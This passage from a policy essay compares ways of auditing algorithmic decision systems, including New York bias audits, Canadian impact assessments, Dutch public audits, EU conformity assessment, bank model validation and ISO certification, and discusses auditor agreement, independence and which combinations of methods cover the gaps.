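New York provides an unplanned example of two reviewers disagreeing about the same audits. The city's enforcement department found one problem in a set of published bias audits, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Both were applying the same short law, which includes a formula. Methods that depend on words such as "adequate" or "mature" probably leave more room for disagreement.

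A study of agreement would have to allow for chance. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 systems, and each passes 80 and fails 20. They give the same verdict on 74, which sounds respectable. But two auditors who passed 80% of systems at random would agree on 68 of them on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the auditors achieved:

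kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this case, at least one auditor failed each of 33 systems, but both failed only seven of them. A company with a poor system could look for the more lenient auditor.

### The methods side by side

The table gives the usual arrangement for each method.

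| Method | Who checks | Access | Timing | Process or outcome | Safety | Publication | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian impact assessment | The department, with an outside reviewer from Level II | Full, with rights to test bought software | Before launch, then on a schedule | Mostly process | Asks about health and well-being | Answers, and the review or a summary | More safeguards; government sanctions for breaches |
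| Californian risk assessment | The business | Full | Before use, then at least every three years | Process | Includes physical and psychological harm | None | The agency can investigate and fine |
| ICO audit | The regulator | Documents, interviews, some tests | Usually in use | Mostly process | Mainly data security | Summary | Recommendations, rarely enforcement |
| Dutch public audit | An independent public office | Documents, interviews, the model | In use | Mostly process | Data security and reliability | Named verdicts | Recommendations and political pressure |
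| New York bias audit | A private auditor the employer can choose and pay | Selection data | Yearly | Outcome | None | Impact ratios | None under the audit law |
| EU conformity assessment for hiring and credit | The provider | Full | Before sale, from December 2027 | Both | Health, safety and rights | Registration, not test data | No lawful sale; withdrawal or fines |
| Bank model validation | Staff independent of the developers | Full, except for bought models | Before and during use | Both | Mainly financial loss | None | The bank corrects or limits the model |
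| NHS safety case | The maker and the user, with a clinical safety officer | Split between them | Before and during use | Both | The main purpose | Usually none | Redesign or no launch, but little outside checking |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body the company pays | Documents, interviews | Yearly visits | Process | Only through the company's own risk assessment | Certificate | Loss of the certificate |
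| AI Verify and paired testing | The company or a specialist tester | The working system | Before or during use | Mostly outcome | Depends on the tests chosen | Voluntary | None |
| Private assurance firm | A firm the client chooses and pays | Set by contract | Set by contract | Either | Set by contract | The client decides | Set by contract |

Outside auditors paid by the firm they audit are further from the product than its developers are, but payment can give the client influence over the audit's scope, as at HireVue, and over its publication, as in New York. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the new system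 reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show that the source of payment was decisive.

Control over an audit may matter as much as who pays for it. The researchers who audited Pymetrics had secured the freedom to publish, and the UK regulator can reject the approved person a company nominates and pays. A bank's validator is an employee but may be able to stop a model that a hired auditor could only criticise.

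Nobody has shown that process checks predict good outcomes for these systems. Kim and colleagues treat the link as a widely accepted premise and acknowledge that they didn't test it. The Dutch auditors failed three algorithms, mainly over IT controls, and passed the tool that helps decide who is fit to drive, but they didn't measure how often any of the four was wrong about people. On the Canadian form, the insurance model earned two points because the department had a documented process for testing its data for bias, regardless of what the tests found.

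Process checks are still worth doing because they find faults that outcome tests can't, such as a former employee who can still change the code. Researchers could test whether process grades predict error rates by grading the procedures behind many similar tools and comparing the grades with error rates measured a year later. Until someone does, a good process grade is evidence that an organisation could notice and correct its mistakes, but only weak evidence that it makes few.

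Certificates transfer only partly between settings. A supplier's procedures for approving updates may be equally good whichever employer buys its software, so every customer within a management certificate's stated scope can reasonably rely on it. Performance figures transfer badly, as the UK government's example of a ranking tool and New York's pooled audits show, and a safety case depends on local staffing. The Singapore pilot's first lesson was similar, since testers had to decide again in each setting which failures mattered.

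### Combinations that cover the gaps

The UK government advises organisations to combine several techniques and to use more of them where the risk is higher. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much more useful alongside a technical test than alongside an ICO-style governance audit, which would largely examine the same policies as the certification. The test shows how one version of the software performs, and the certified procedures make it less likely that someone will change that version without a new test.

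A Dutch-style public audit would gain most from adding outcome figures like New York's. The Dutch auditors found that the police hadn't checked their crime forecasts for bias, and they could have compared the forecasts across neighbourhoods themselves. New York's audits need an examiner with the power to inspect how employers use their tools, so that employers can't decide without anyone checking that the law doesn't apply to them.

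Canada's questionnaire is a quick way to decide which systems need a thorough review, but it depends on honest and well-informed answers. If outsiders also reviewed a random sample of Level I systems, departments would have less reason to underrate the risks of their systems, and the government would learn how often they do.

When many organisations buy the same software, the supplier and each user should test what they can see. The supplier can provide the conformity assessment, with error rates for each group. The user can then run a pilot on its own cases and, where a mistake could injure someone, write a safety case for its own staff and procedures. A benefits office, for example, might use the supplier's figures to reject a poor tool early, and spend its own money finding out what happens to claimants when its caseworkers start to rely on a better one.
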